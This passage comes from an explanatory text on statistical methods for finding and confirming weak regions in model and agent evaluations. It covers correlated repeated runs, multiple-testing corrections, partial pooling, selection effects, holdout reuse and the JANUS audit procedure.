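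Matching also narrows what the test can show. A region that produces many errors only because it contains many sick patients will look normal. The test therefore suits a developer who wants to know whether the model handles similar patients worse there, but not one who wants to know how many people in the region get a wrong diagnosis.

### Repeated runs and related cases

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. They estimate that in five attempts, one agent would solve 15.5% of the problems every time and 52.9%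 at least once, so its results would be mixed on 37%.

Repeated runs therefore add information, but less than new tasks do, because a hard task tends to fail every time. Suppose each result has variance *v*, and any two runs of the same task have correlation *r*. The sum of *m* runs has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

(*v*/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

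Independent runs would give *v*/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates the equivalent number of independent runs as *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *r* is 0.5, a region with 20 tasks and 100 total runs is equivalent to about 33 independent runs. If the agent fails 30% of the time, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 100 independent runs. More runs of the same 20 tasks could never raise the equivalent number above 20/0.5 = 40.

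A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of tool use and reasoning, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. But the paper also gives a formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent. They ran GPT-5 64 times on each of 26 questions from the hardest level of GAIA, and it succeeded 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. The formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points, which the design effect raises to 7.8.

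The same correction applies to different cases from one source. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. The size of the correction varies between benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

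The design effect assumes that each source lies entirely inside or entirely outside the region. If a benchmark contains every maths question in ten languages and the region is "questions in Japanese", each question contributes to both sides. A hard question raises both error rates, so much of its effect cancels out of the gap between them. The tester can compute this gap separately for each question and test whether the average differs from zero. Miller recommends the same pairing when two models answer the same questions. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

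When each source falls entirely inside or outside the region, the simplest remedy is to average the runs or cases from each source and apply Welch's test to the averages. In a permutation test, the tester shuffles whole sources. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also needs to draw whole sources. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters of related results.

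None of these methods makes up for having very few sources. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals corrected for related questions were unreliable in small samples. Anglin (2026) found in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that accurate intervals require adjusting the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size. For example, with five tasks in a region, a 95% interval for the average has four degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, however many times the agent runs each task.

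### From attempts to tasks to scenarios

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) carry uncertainty up from attempts to tasks to scenarios. An agent attempts each task several times. Each region is a scenario, such as retail or banking, made up of tasks that share a set of tools and a starting environment.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success on a task is *ρ*. Over *N* attempts, its observed success rate has variance *ρ*(1 − *ρ*)/*N*. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so *ρ* itself varies between them, with variance *τ*². If *q* is the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), then the average over *M* tasks has variance

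*τ*²/*M* + *q*/(*MN*)

More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. The formula agrees with the design effect if *r* is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *q*), the share of the variance due to differences between tasks. To combine scenarios, Milletarì and Kundu repeat the step with scenarios in place of tasks.

A simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each had an average success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. Based on these figures, unlimited attempts at the same tasks would reduce the standard error only from 7.3 to about 7.1 points.

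The larger figure applies to claims about all tasks of that kind. If the claim is only about these 20 tasks, their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty, and more attempts can make the estimate as precise as needed. Claims about weak regions usually cover all tasks of that kind, because a developer wants to know how the agent will do on untested tasks.

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for a weak region, as Milletarì and Kundu's results for Qwen-3.8-27b show. The model attempted about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios. It did worst in consulting services, with a success rate of 45.7%, compared with an average of 53.3% in the other four. Their standard errors give this 7.6-point gap a *z* of 1.95 and a one-sided p-value of 2.6%. The model must have attempted each task at least 20 times, because they also report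 the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Treating only 20 attempts per task as independent would raise *z* to about 6 and make the evidence look overwhelming.

Even the 2.6% would be a valid p-value only if someone had suspected consulting in advance, but consulting was chosen for this calculation only because it came last of the five.

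## What changes when many regions are searched?

Consulting came last of the five business scenarios, but one of them would come last even if all five were equally hard. In that case, if the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 2.6% or lower would be 1 − 0.974⁵, or about 12%. A search for weak regions usually covers far more than five, and it can find alarmingly high error rates even in a model with no weak region.

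### Forty regions and no weakness

Suppose a model fails on 20% of cases of every kind, and a developer divides 2,000 test cases into 40 regions of 50. Each region should contain about 10 failures, but the number varies by chance. The binomial distribution gives the probability that a particular region has 15 or more, which is an error rate of at least 30%:

P(15 or more) = sum of C(50, *x*) × 0.2^*x* × 0.8^(50 − *x*) for *x* from 15 to 50 ≈ 0.061

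On average, 2.4 of the 40 regions (40 × 0.061) will reach an error rate of 30%. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.939⁴⁰, or about 0.92. The worst region will typically have 16 failures, an error rate of 32%.

Testing each region separately doesn't prevent false alarms. The p-value for 16 failures in 50 is 3.1%, so a tester with a 5% threshold would call that region weak. But even if none of the 40 regions is weak, the chance that at least one has 16 or more failures is 71%. Larger searches produce more false alarms. If none of SliceLine's 39,000 combinations in the census data were weak, a 5% threshold would still flag nearly 2,000 of them on average.

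### Limiting the chance of any false report

The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one region falsely. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to limit it. To keep the rate at or below *α* with *m* tests, the tester reports a region only if its p-value is at most *α*/*m*. This works because the probability of at least one false report can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of each false report, which here is at most *m* × *α*/*m* = *α*. The limit holds even if the tests are dependent.

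With 40 regions and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.00125, and a region needs 20 failures in 50 to reach it. The chance of any false report falls from 71% to just under 4%, but the test also misses more real weaknesses:

| True error rate of a region | Chance of reporting it at 5%, uncorrected | Chance of reporting it with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no weakness) | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 43% | 8% |
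| 40% | 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 94% |

Holm's method has the same guarantee and slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with *α*/*m*, the next with *α*/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, applied both corrections to six language models that had answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly at the 5% level without correction, and three still did after either correction.

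Sometimes the correction makes no difference because there is too little data for any conclusion. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language was unidentified and 4 of 46 in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap was not significant even before Holm's correction, and the comparison had about 11% power, as estimated by simulation.

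### Limiting the share of false reports

A developer who plans to check every candidate on new cases can tolerate a few false ones, so the relevant measure is the share of reported regions that are false. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. On average, the analyst will find 8 real correlations and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings will be wrong.

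In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all those reported, counting the share as zero when nothing is reported. To keep this rate at or below *q*, the tester sorts the *m* regions by p-value, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at or below (*i*/*m*) × *q*. The tester then reports the first *i* regions.

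Here are the thresholds for eight regions at a level of 0.10. The last column is for a stricter version of the procedure, described below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |
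| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.0230 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.0750 | 0.0276 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 | 0.0322 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.0125 | 0.1000 | 0.0368 |

Bonferroni keeps the first three regions, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first five. Benjamini–Hochberg can keep a region whose p-value is above its own threshold if a larger p-value meets its threshold. For example, if the fourth p-value were 0.055 and the fifth 0.060, the fourth would be above its threshold of 0.05, but the fifth would meet its threshold, so both regions would be kept.

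Bonferroni limits the chance of falsely reporting any region to at most 10%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false share of reported regions to at most 10% on average over many searches, but the share in a single search can be much higher. When no region is weak, every report is false, so the two error rates are the same. In the 40-region example, Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% level would therefore report something at most 5% of the time.

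Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their method for screening, such as testing many chemicals as potential drugs, where too many false leads would burden the confirmation stage. A search for weak regions similarly screens many candidates before confirming some of them. Their example is a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons. Three were significant with the Bonferroni correction at 5%, and their method added a fourth, lower mortality.

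### When the tests are related

Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independent tests, but "snow" and "snow, at night" share cases, so their p-values tend to rise and fall together. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high test result for a region with no weakness never makes high results for the other regions less likely.

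Comparing each region with the remaining cases can break this condition. If the regions don't overlap, an extra failure in one of them makes every other region look slightly better. With 40 regions of equal size, the correlation between any two gaps is only −1/39, so the effect is probably small, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a version that is valid under any dependence between the tests. The tester divides *q* by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* and proceeds as before. For eight regions the divisor is 2.72, and only three of the five regions pass the stricter thresholds. For 40 regions it is 4.28, so a nominal level of 10% becomes 2.3%.

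Bonferroni also remains valid when tests are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of simulations, compared with the 26% that independent tests would give.

A max-statistic permutation test measures how related the tests are and sets the threshold accordingly. It extends the shuffling test for a single region:

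1. Compute the gap for every region, divided by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the pass-or-fail results among all the cases, leaving each case's properties unchanged.
3. Recompute every region's standardised gap and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the value that the largest gap exceeds in only 5% of shuffles.
5. Report each region whose real standardised gap is above that value.

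Two regions with nearly the same cases will have nearly the same gap in every shuffle, so including both raises the threshold barely more than including one. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) analyses a version that records the smallest p-value instead of the largest gap. If the tests fall into *B* blocks of identical tests, the correct p-value threshold is 1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*B*), which is close to *α*/*B*. With *α* = 0.05, 40 regions made up of 10 regions in four versions each would have a threshold of 0.0051 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00125. For 40 separate regions, the permutation test gains almost nothing over Bonferroni.

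Like Bonferroni, this method limits the familywise error rate. The guarantee holds when no region is weak. When some regions are weak, it holds only if a real weakness in one region does not change the distribution of test results for the sound regions. Meinshausen and colleagues give examples where they say this condition holds. One has nearly the same form as a region search, with Fisher's exact test used to test each of many properties for a link to one outcome.

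All these corrections must count every region the search could have reported. The tree in the earlier example chose three of 20 yes-or-no properties and found a leaf with 20 failures in 50. There are 1,140 ways to choose three properties and eight combinations of answers for each, which makes 9,120 possible regions. Bonferroni's 5% threshold is then about 0.0000055, and the leaf's p-value of 0.0009 is far above it. A permutation test can also account for all these regions by rerunning the whole search on each shuffle and recording the worst leaf. Testing the leaf on fresh cases is simpler. Repantis and colleagues instead set their threshold with decoys, which are made-up properties unrelated to the failures.

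### Slice Finder

Chung and colleagues built a correction into their search tool, Slice Finder. It first examines regions defined by one property, then those defined by two, and so on. Within each level, it tests larger regions first and, among regions of equal size, those with larger effects. If a region has an effect size *d* above the user's minimum and a significant Welch's t-test, Slice Finder reports it and doesn't divide it further. Otherwise, the tool divides the region by adding another property and tests the resulting regions. The search ends when it has found as many regions as the user asked for.

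Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg require the total number of tests in advance, but the number of tests Slice Finder runs depends on when its user stops. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the tester starts with a budget of *α*(1 − *α*). Before each test, the tester stakes part of it by choosing a threshold *a*. If the p-value is at or below *a*, the tester reports the region and the budget grows by *α*. Otherwise, the budget shrinks by *a*/(1 − *a*). Testing stops when the budget reaches zero.

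Slice Finder stakes the whole budget on every test, a policy called "best-foot-forward". This policy suits searches where the real weaknesses come early, which Chung and colleagues expect here because large regions with large effects tend to be significant.

The order of testing can greatly affect the results. With the eight p-values from the table, *α* = 0.10 and no single stake above 0.10, testing from smallest to largest finds the same five regions as Benjamini–Hochberg. Testing from largest to smallest finds none, because the first test, with a p-value of 0.70, uses up the entire budget. Even in that order, a tester who staked only a tenth of the budget each time would find the region with a p-value of 0.001.

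Alpha-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, which in Chung and colleagues' version is the expected number of false reports divided by the expected number of all reports. *SAFFRON* (2018) notes that the original method provably controls only this marginal rate, not the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of reports that are false. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two rates can be very different. Suppose half of all audits report one region that isn't actually weak, and the other half report 99 regions that all are. The marginal rate is 0.5/50, or 1%, but the false discovery rate is 50%.

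Slice Finder's guarantee has another problem, because the tool runs its significance test only on regions that have already passed the effect-size check on the same data. When a region is small compared with the rest, *t* is roughly *d* × √*n*. With a minimum *d* of 0.4, as in several of the experiments, a region of 50 cases that barely meets the minimum has a *t* of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.3%. It will therefore usually pass the significance test too, even if its gap is pure chance. Among 1,000 regions of 50 cases with no real weakness, about three would pass both checks. The problem hardly matters for regions of 1,000 cases, because the same minimum requires a *t* of about 12.6, which chance almost never produces.

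Chung and colleagues compared three corrections on the census data. Alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni, and the regions from alpha-investing were slightly more accurate than those from the other two. But they contradict themselves on false discoveries, first suggesting that the more powerful methods had a higher false discovery rate and then saying that Bonferroni's was high. The first claim is more plausible, because at the same level Bonferroni reports only those of the Benjamini–Hochberg regions that have the smallest p-values.

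The lists of weak regions in the paper come from experiments that skipped the significance test. A decision-tree search of the census data included regions of five and seven people. The main search ranked married people first (14,065 people), husbands second (12,463) and wives third (1,406). Husbands and wives together make up nearly all the married people, so the three regions amount to about one discovery. Such duplicates can make a false discovery rate look lower than it is. If one of five reported regions is false and three of the others describe the same weakness, the false region is 20% of the reports but a third of the distinct findings.

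A search can also include the penalty in its scoring. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that builds an ordered list of non-overlapping regions. The algorithm adds a region only if doing so shortens the description of the data by more than the length of the region's own description. The paper shows that this rule is equivalent to a Bayesian test plus a penalty for multiple testing. On 54 datasets, the algorithm's regions generalised better to unseen data than those of competing methods.

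### Flagging weak groups and certifying adequate ones

Cherian and Candès distinguish flagging a group as weak from certifying that its performance is adequate. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so they limit the false discovery rate for flags and the familywise error rate for certificates.

To flag groups, the auditor chooses a tolerance, such as five points above the average error rate. The null hypothesis for each group is that its gap from the average is within the tolerance. The auditor estimates the uncertainty of each gap with the bootstrap, tests how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. Cherian and Candès prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples for pass-or-fail results, even when groups overlap, provided the target (here, the average error rate) is known in advance. They expect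 the same when the auditor has to estimate the target. In tests on census data with a 10% limit, the actual false discovery rate was well below the limit at every sample size, because few groups have gaps exactly at the tolerance and the test is conservative for the others.

To certify groups, the auditor puts an upper bound on every group's gap so that all the bounds are correct at once with, say, 90% probability. A single bootstrap gives all the bounds. The auditor draws a new dataset of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, computes how far each group's gap has moved, and records only the largest movement, after some scaling. After several hundred repetitions, the 90th percentile of the recorded values sets the margin to add to each observed gap.

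Because the bounds hold for all groups together, the auditor can look at the results, pick any group and still rely on its bound. The bootstrap accounts for the correlation between overlapping groups, so the margins can be smaller than Bonferroni's. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès audited a model whose ranges should have contained the true value 90% of the time. They used 4,000 cases to bound how often the ranges did so in each of 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input at once. They could state with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval that covered a fifth of the input's span.

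The scaling is necessary because error rates in small groups can change sharply between resamples. With three cases, the rate can jump from 0% to 100%. Without scaling, the smallest groups would nearly always show the largest movement, so even the largest groups would get a margin suited to the smallest.

Cherian and Candès first multiply each movement by the square of the group's share of the cases. This makes the calculation stable, but the margin grows in proportion to 1/share². A group with 5% of the cases gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 50%, although its standard error is only about three times as large. Their improved version makes the margin proportional to 1/√share, like the standard error. Below a minimum share, which they set at 1%, the margin again grows faster than the standard error, so that tiny groups can't dominate. The improved version gives somewhat looser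 bounds for the largest groups than the first version does.

The guarantee applies to large samples. In a simulation with a regression model, bounds meant to hold all at once with 90% confidence did so in 81% of trials with 200 cases and in 88% with 1,600. An auditor with a few hundred cases should therefore treat the stated confidence as too high.

Failing to flag a region as weak does not show that it meets a performance requirement. Suppose the requirement in the 40-region example is an error rate below 30%, and every region has a true error rate of 20%. With 50 cases per region and a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, the tester can certify a region only if it has at most five failures. Each region has only a 4.8% chance of this, so on average the tester would certify about two of the 40 and have too little evidence about the rest.

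### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès applied both methods to COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, using the news organisation ProPublica's records of 6,781 defendants. They formed 58 groups from combinations of race, sex and age (the paper also gives the number as 48). They searched for groups with false-alarm rates more than five percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%.

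Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The audit narrowed this down to younger Black defendants. It also flagged nearly every group of people under 25, so the problem affects young defendants more generally.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had argued that fairness should instead be measured by the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants with that label, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants. They tested only one group, so they didn't need to correct for testing many. They then computed intervals for all the subgroups at once. These intervals supported Northpointe's claim of equal performance for several Black subgroups, but not all.

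By the same measure, the flagging method found three groups at least five points below the average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so poor predictions for young white women may account for much of the weakness in all three.

### Estimating the size of a gap with partial pooling

Corrections affect which regions to report, but they don't change the estimated error rates. In the 40-region example, the worst region's estimate is still 32%, although its true rate is 20%. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, notes that separate estimates for each group can exaggerate differences, especially in small or noisy groups. Partial pooling reduces this exaggeration by moving each estimate towards the overall average.

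The usual model has two levels. The true rates of the regions follow a normal distribution around the overall average, with standard deviation *τ*. Each observed rate then varies around its region's true rate, with standard error *s*. The best estimate for a region is

pooled rate = overall rate + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)] × (observed rate − overall rate)

Suppose true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around an average of 20%, and a region of 50 cases has an observed rate of 32%. The standard error is 5.7 points, so the fraction in brackets is 16/(16 + 32), or one third. The estimate moves from 32% to 20 + 12/3 = 24%. Its remaining uncertainty is about 3.3 points, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is about 3%. For a region of 500 cases with the same observed rate, the estimate would shrink only to 30%.

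In practice, the tester has to estimate *τ* from the data. The variance of the observed rates across regions should be about *τ*² + *s*², so subtracting *s*² gives an estimate of *τ*². If all 40 regions have a true rate of 20%, the observed rates will vary about as much as they would by chance alone. The estimate of *τ* will be close to zero, and pooling will move the worst region's estimated rate most or all of the way back to 20%.

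Pooling makes the estimates fit the existing data less closely but generally improves predictions for new data, as *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations of clinical-trial subgroups in which pooling had a much lower mean squared error. Those simulations typically covered 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance, rather than a search through thousands.

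The model assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect any particular region to be worse than the others. If engineers already expect snow to be difficult, pulling its error rate towards the average of all weather conditions would ignore some of what they know. They could instead pool the snow regions together.

Pooling also assumes that the true failure rates follow a bell curve, in which extreme regions are very rare. Suppose 39 regions have a true rate of 20% and one has a true rate of 40%. The standard deviation of the true rates is then only 3.2 points. If the weak region shows 20 failures in 50, pooling reduces its estimate from 40% to about 25% and gives only about a 4% probability that its true rate exceeds 30%. The Bonferroni test would report this region, because 20 failures just reaches the test's threshold.

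*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of methods for combining data from different patient groups, describes two variants that reduce this problem. One pools less when the groups differ widely. The other sorts groups into clusters with similar results and pools only within each cluster. An extreme region could then form its own cluster and keep most of its observed rate, even if it looks extreme only by chance.

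## Why must a suspected weakness be tested on fresh cases?

A region's observed error rate is its true rate plus some luck. If a developer picks the region in advance, the luck averages out over many such tests. But if the developer picks it because its observed error rate was high, bad luck probably contributed to the choice, so the observed rate is too high on average. This is called the selection effect, or the winner's curse. A developer can use partial pooling to try to estimate the size of the effect from the same cases that produced it. Testing the region on fresh cases removes the effect, because those cases played no part in the choice.

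### The worst of forty regions, tested again

The worst of the 40 equal regions in the earlier example typically has 16 failures in 50 cases, although its true error rate is 20%. If the developer draws 50 fresh cases from that region, about 10 will be failures, and the chance of 16 or more is 3.1%. The apparent weakness disappears without any change to the model, so if the developer had retrained the model between the two tests, the retraining would seem to have worked even if it had no effect.

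Selection exaggerates real weaknesses too. If a region has a true error rate of 30%, then with the Bonferroni correction for 40 regions it needs 20 failures in 50 cases to be flagged, which happens 8% of the time. When it is flagged, it has 21 failures on average, so its reported error rate is 42% and its reported gap is more than double the real gap of 10 points. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false findings but makes this exaggeration worse, because a moderate weakness passes only when its sample has unusually many failures.

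The effect shrinks as the regions grow. With 5,000 cases in each of the 40 regions, the worst region's measured rate would exceed its true rate by only about 1.2 points.

### What to fix before the second test

The developer can randomly split the existing cases into a discovery set and a confirmation set, or search all of them for weak regions and collect new cases afterwards. Related cases must stay in the same set. If frames from one snowy street end up in both, a peculiarity of that street can make the region look weak in both.

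The developer writes down every detail of the hypothesis before anyone sees a result from the confirmation set. The hypothesis includes a rule, with any numerical cutoffs, for deciding whether a new case belongs to the region. In the audits by Repantis and colleagues, for example, a "long" question is one with more words than the median question in the discovery set, and the same number of words is the cutoff in the confirmation set. The developer also specifies the comparator, the direction of the gap, the minimum gap, the scoring rule, the statistical test and the number of candidates.

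Each choice left open until the results are in raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose the model is no weaker in snow. If "snow" could also mean heavy snow, snow at night, snow on the sign or snow on the road, and the five versions share few cases, the chance that at least one shows 16 or more failures in 50 is about 15% instead of 3.1%. Leaving open whether the model should do better or worse in snow roughly doubles the chance of a false finding. If the required gap isn't fixed in advance, a developer who wanted 10 points but found 7 may decide that 5 is enough.

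In medicine, *Research methods for subgrouping low back pain* likewise separates studies that propose hypotheses from studies that test them, and requires an independent sample for the test. According to the paper, resampling the original data, for example with the bootstrap, is an inadequate substitute. Resampling shows how much a result depends on individual cases, but every resample is drawn from the same data, including any patterns that arose by chance.

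A suspected weakness needs testing on fresh cases even if its p-value is very small. *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, a review of pneumonia treatment, cites a trial in which the benefit of surgery on the neck arteries varied with the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001). The review notes that this result would have been hard to ignore if the property had been more plausible. It recommends replication in data that were unavailable when the researchers registered their hypothesis.

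### Why a confirmation set wears out

A tester can use one confirmation set for several candidates if they are all fixed beforehand and the tester corrects for their number. This no longer works once a result from the set influences the next candidate. Suppose "signs in snow" fails its test, and the developer looks through the confirmation images and notices that most of the missed signs were photographed at dusk. Testing "signs in snow at dusk" on the same images would not be an independent check, because the developer used them to choose that candidate.

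Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how far this can mislead. They simulated 20,000 cases with 10,000 attributes each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They searched half of the cases for attributes that seemed to predict the label, and kept those that also passed a check on the other half (the holdout set). They then combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier, which scored over 63% accuracy on the same holdout set. Cross-validation or the bootstrap would not have solved the problem, because either would have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

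Their remedy is a reusable holdout. The developer can study the discovery set freely, but only a program called Thresholdout has access to the holdout set. It works as follows:

1. The developer asks for an average over cases, such as an error rate.
2. The program computes this average on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the discovery average. The developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
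4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single case, so later questions can't be tailored to the holdout set's peculiarities. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their experiment with random labels, the program gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When they made 20 attributes truly informative, the search still found a good classifier.

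The guarantee is of little use for a typical search for weak regions. If a developer wants 40 answers, all accurate to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and allows for five disagreements, the formula in the paper's theorem requires a holdout set of about 6 million cases. The experiment used 10,000, with settings below those the proof requires. Small regions are also hard to test, because a region with a fortieth of the cases can change the overall average by at most 2.5 points, less than the experiment's threshold of 4 points. The program would have to compare averages within the region, where there are far fewer cases.

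A simpler safeguard is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) takes this approach, and Dwork and colleagues analyse a version of it. There are so few possible sequences of yes-or-no answers that a tester can count every candidate the developer might have proposed in response. Suppose the developer may test up to 20 candidates and must stop after the third one that passes. Then 1,350 different sequences of answers could precede a candidate, and a Bonferroni correction for 1,350 tests covers every candidate that might follow. A region of 50 cases would need 23 failures to pass, rather than the 16 needed for a single frozen candidate.

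### JANUS: decoys, then a second sample

JANUS, an audit procedure by Repantis and colleagues, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and computes each property's gap on the discovery set. To find out how large a gap chance can produce, it creates decoys, each a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the cases. Shuffling keeps the group sizes the same but removes any link to the errors.

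Let *L* be the number of real properties and *K* the number of decoys. For a threshold *t*, let *R*(*t*) and *D*(*t*) be the numbers of real properties and decoys whose gap, in either direction, is at least *t*. The estimated share of false findings is

estimated false share = (*L*/*K*) × *D*(*t*) / max(1, *R*(*t*))

JANUS picks the smallest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys reach the same threshold.

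The properties that pass go on to the confirmation set. JANUS reports a property if both groups there have enough cases and the gap is in the same direction as before and at least 10 points. This holdout rule is not a significance test. If a property splits a confirmation set of 80 cases evenly, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points, and a property with no real effect would pass about one time in five. An uneven split increases both figures. A true gap of exactly 10 points would pass only about half the time, however large the confirmation set.

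The main test used the 160 questions about linked tables, with 80 in each set. The researchers had built in the difficulty of long lookup chains, so they knew that JANUS should find it. It confirmed six of the 10 properties:

| Property | Gap in discovery (points) | Gap in confirmation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and an indirect question | +55 | +42 |
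| Long chain, an indirect question and confusable names | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusable names | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and tables flattened into running text | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | −25 | −30 |

The three largest gaps shrank on the fresh questions and the three smallest grew, as we would expect if luck had inflated the large gaps and reduced the small ones. The last property is a strength, since the model made fewer errors on questions that had it. The other five all involve long chains and amount to one finding. Confusable names and flattened text add nothing to that finding, because the error rate was 65% for long chains in general, 62.5% for those with confusable names, and 57.5% for those in flattened text.

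On two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no weak regions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 wrong on the shorter questions of LongBench v2, a test of long documents. None of the seven properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine, given the same results, found regions with error rates of 55 to 57% on MuSiQue and 85 to 93% on LongBench v2. These regions were combinations of properties that JANUS had not tested, so they remain candidates, neither confirmed nor refuted.

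A separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split and 34 properties, illustrates the selection effect. Twenty properties had a gap of at least 10 points on the discovery set, but only one exceeded the threshold set by the decoys. Questions whose documents were dense in named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the others (p = 0.008, or 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment). On the confirmation set, their error rate was only 5 points lower. Repantis and colleagues say this is consistent with selection having exaggerated the gap but does not show that the true gap is zero. With 58 confirmation cases, the standard error is about 13 points, so a true gap of 25 points in the same direction is still possible.

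Three of the 20 properties would have passed the holdout rule if JANUS had skipped the decoys. That is not evidence that the three mark real weaknesses, because about four or five of 20 would pass by chance alone.

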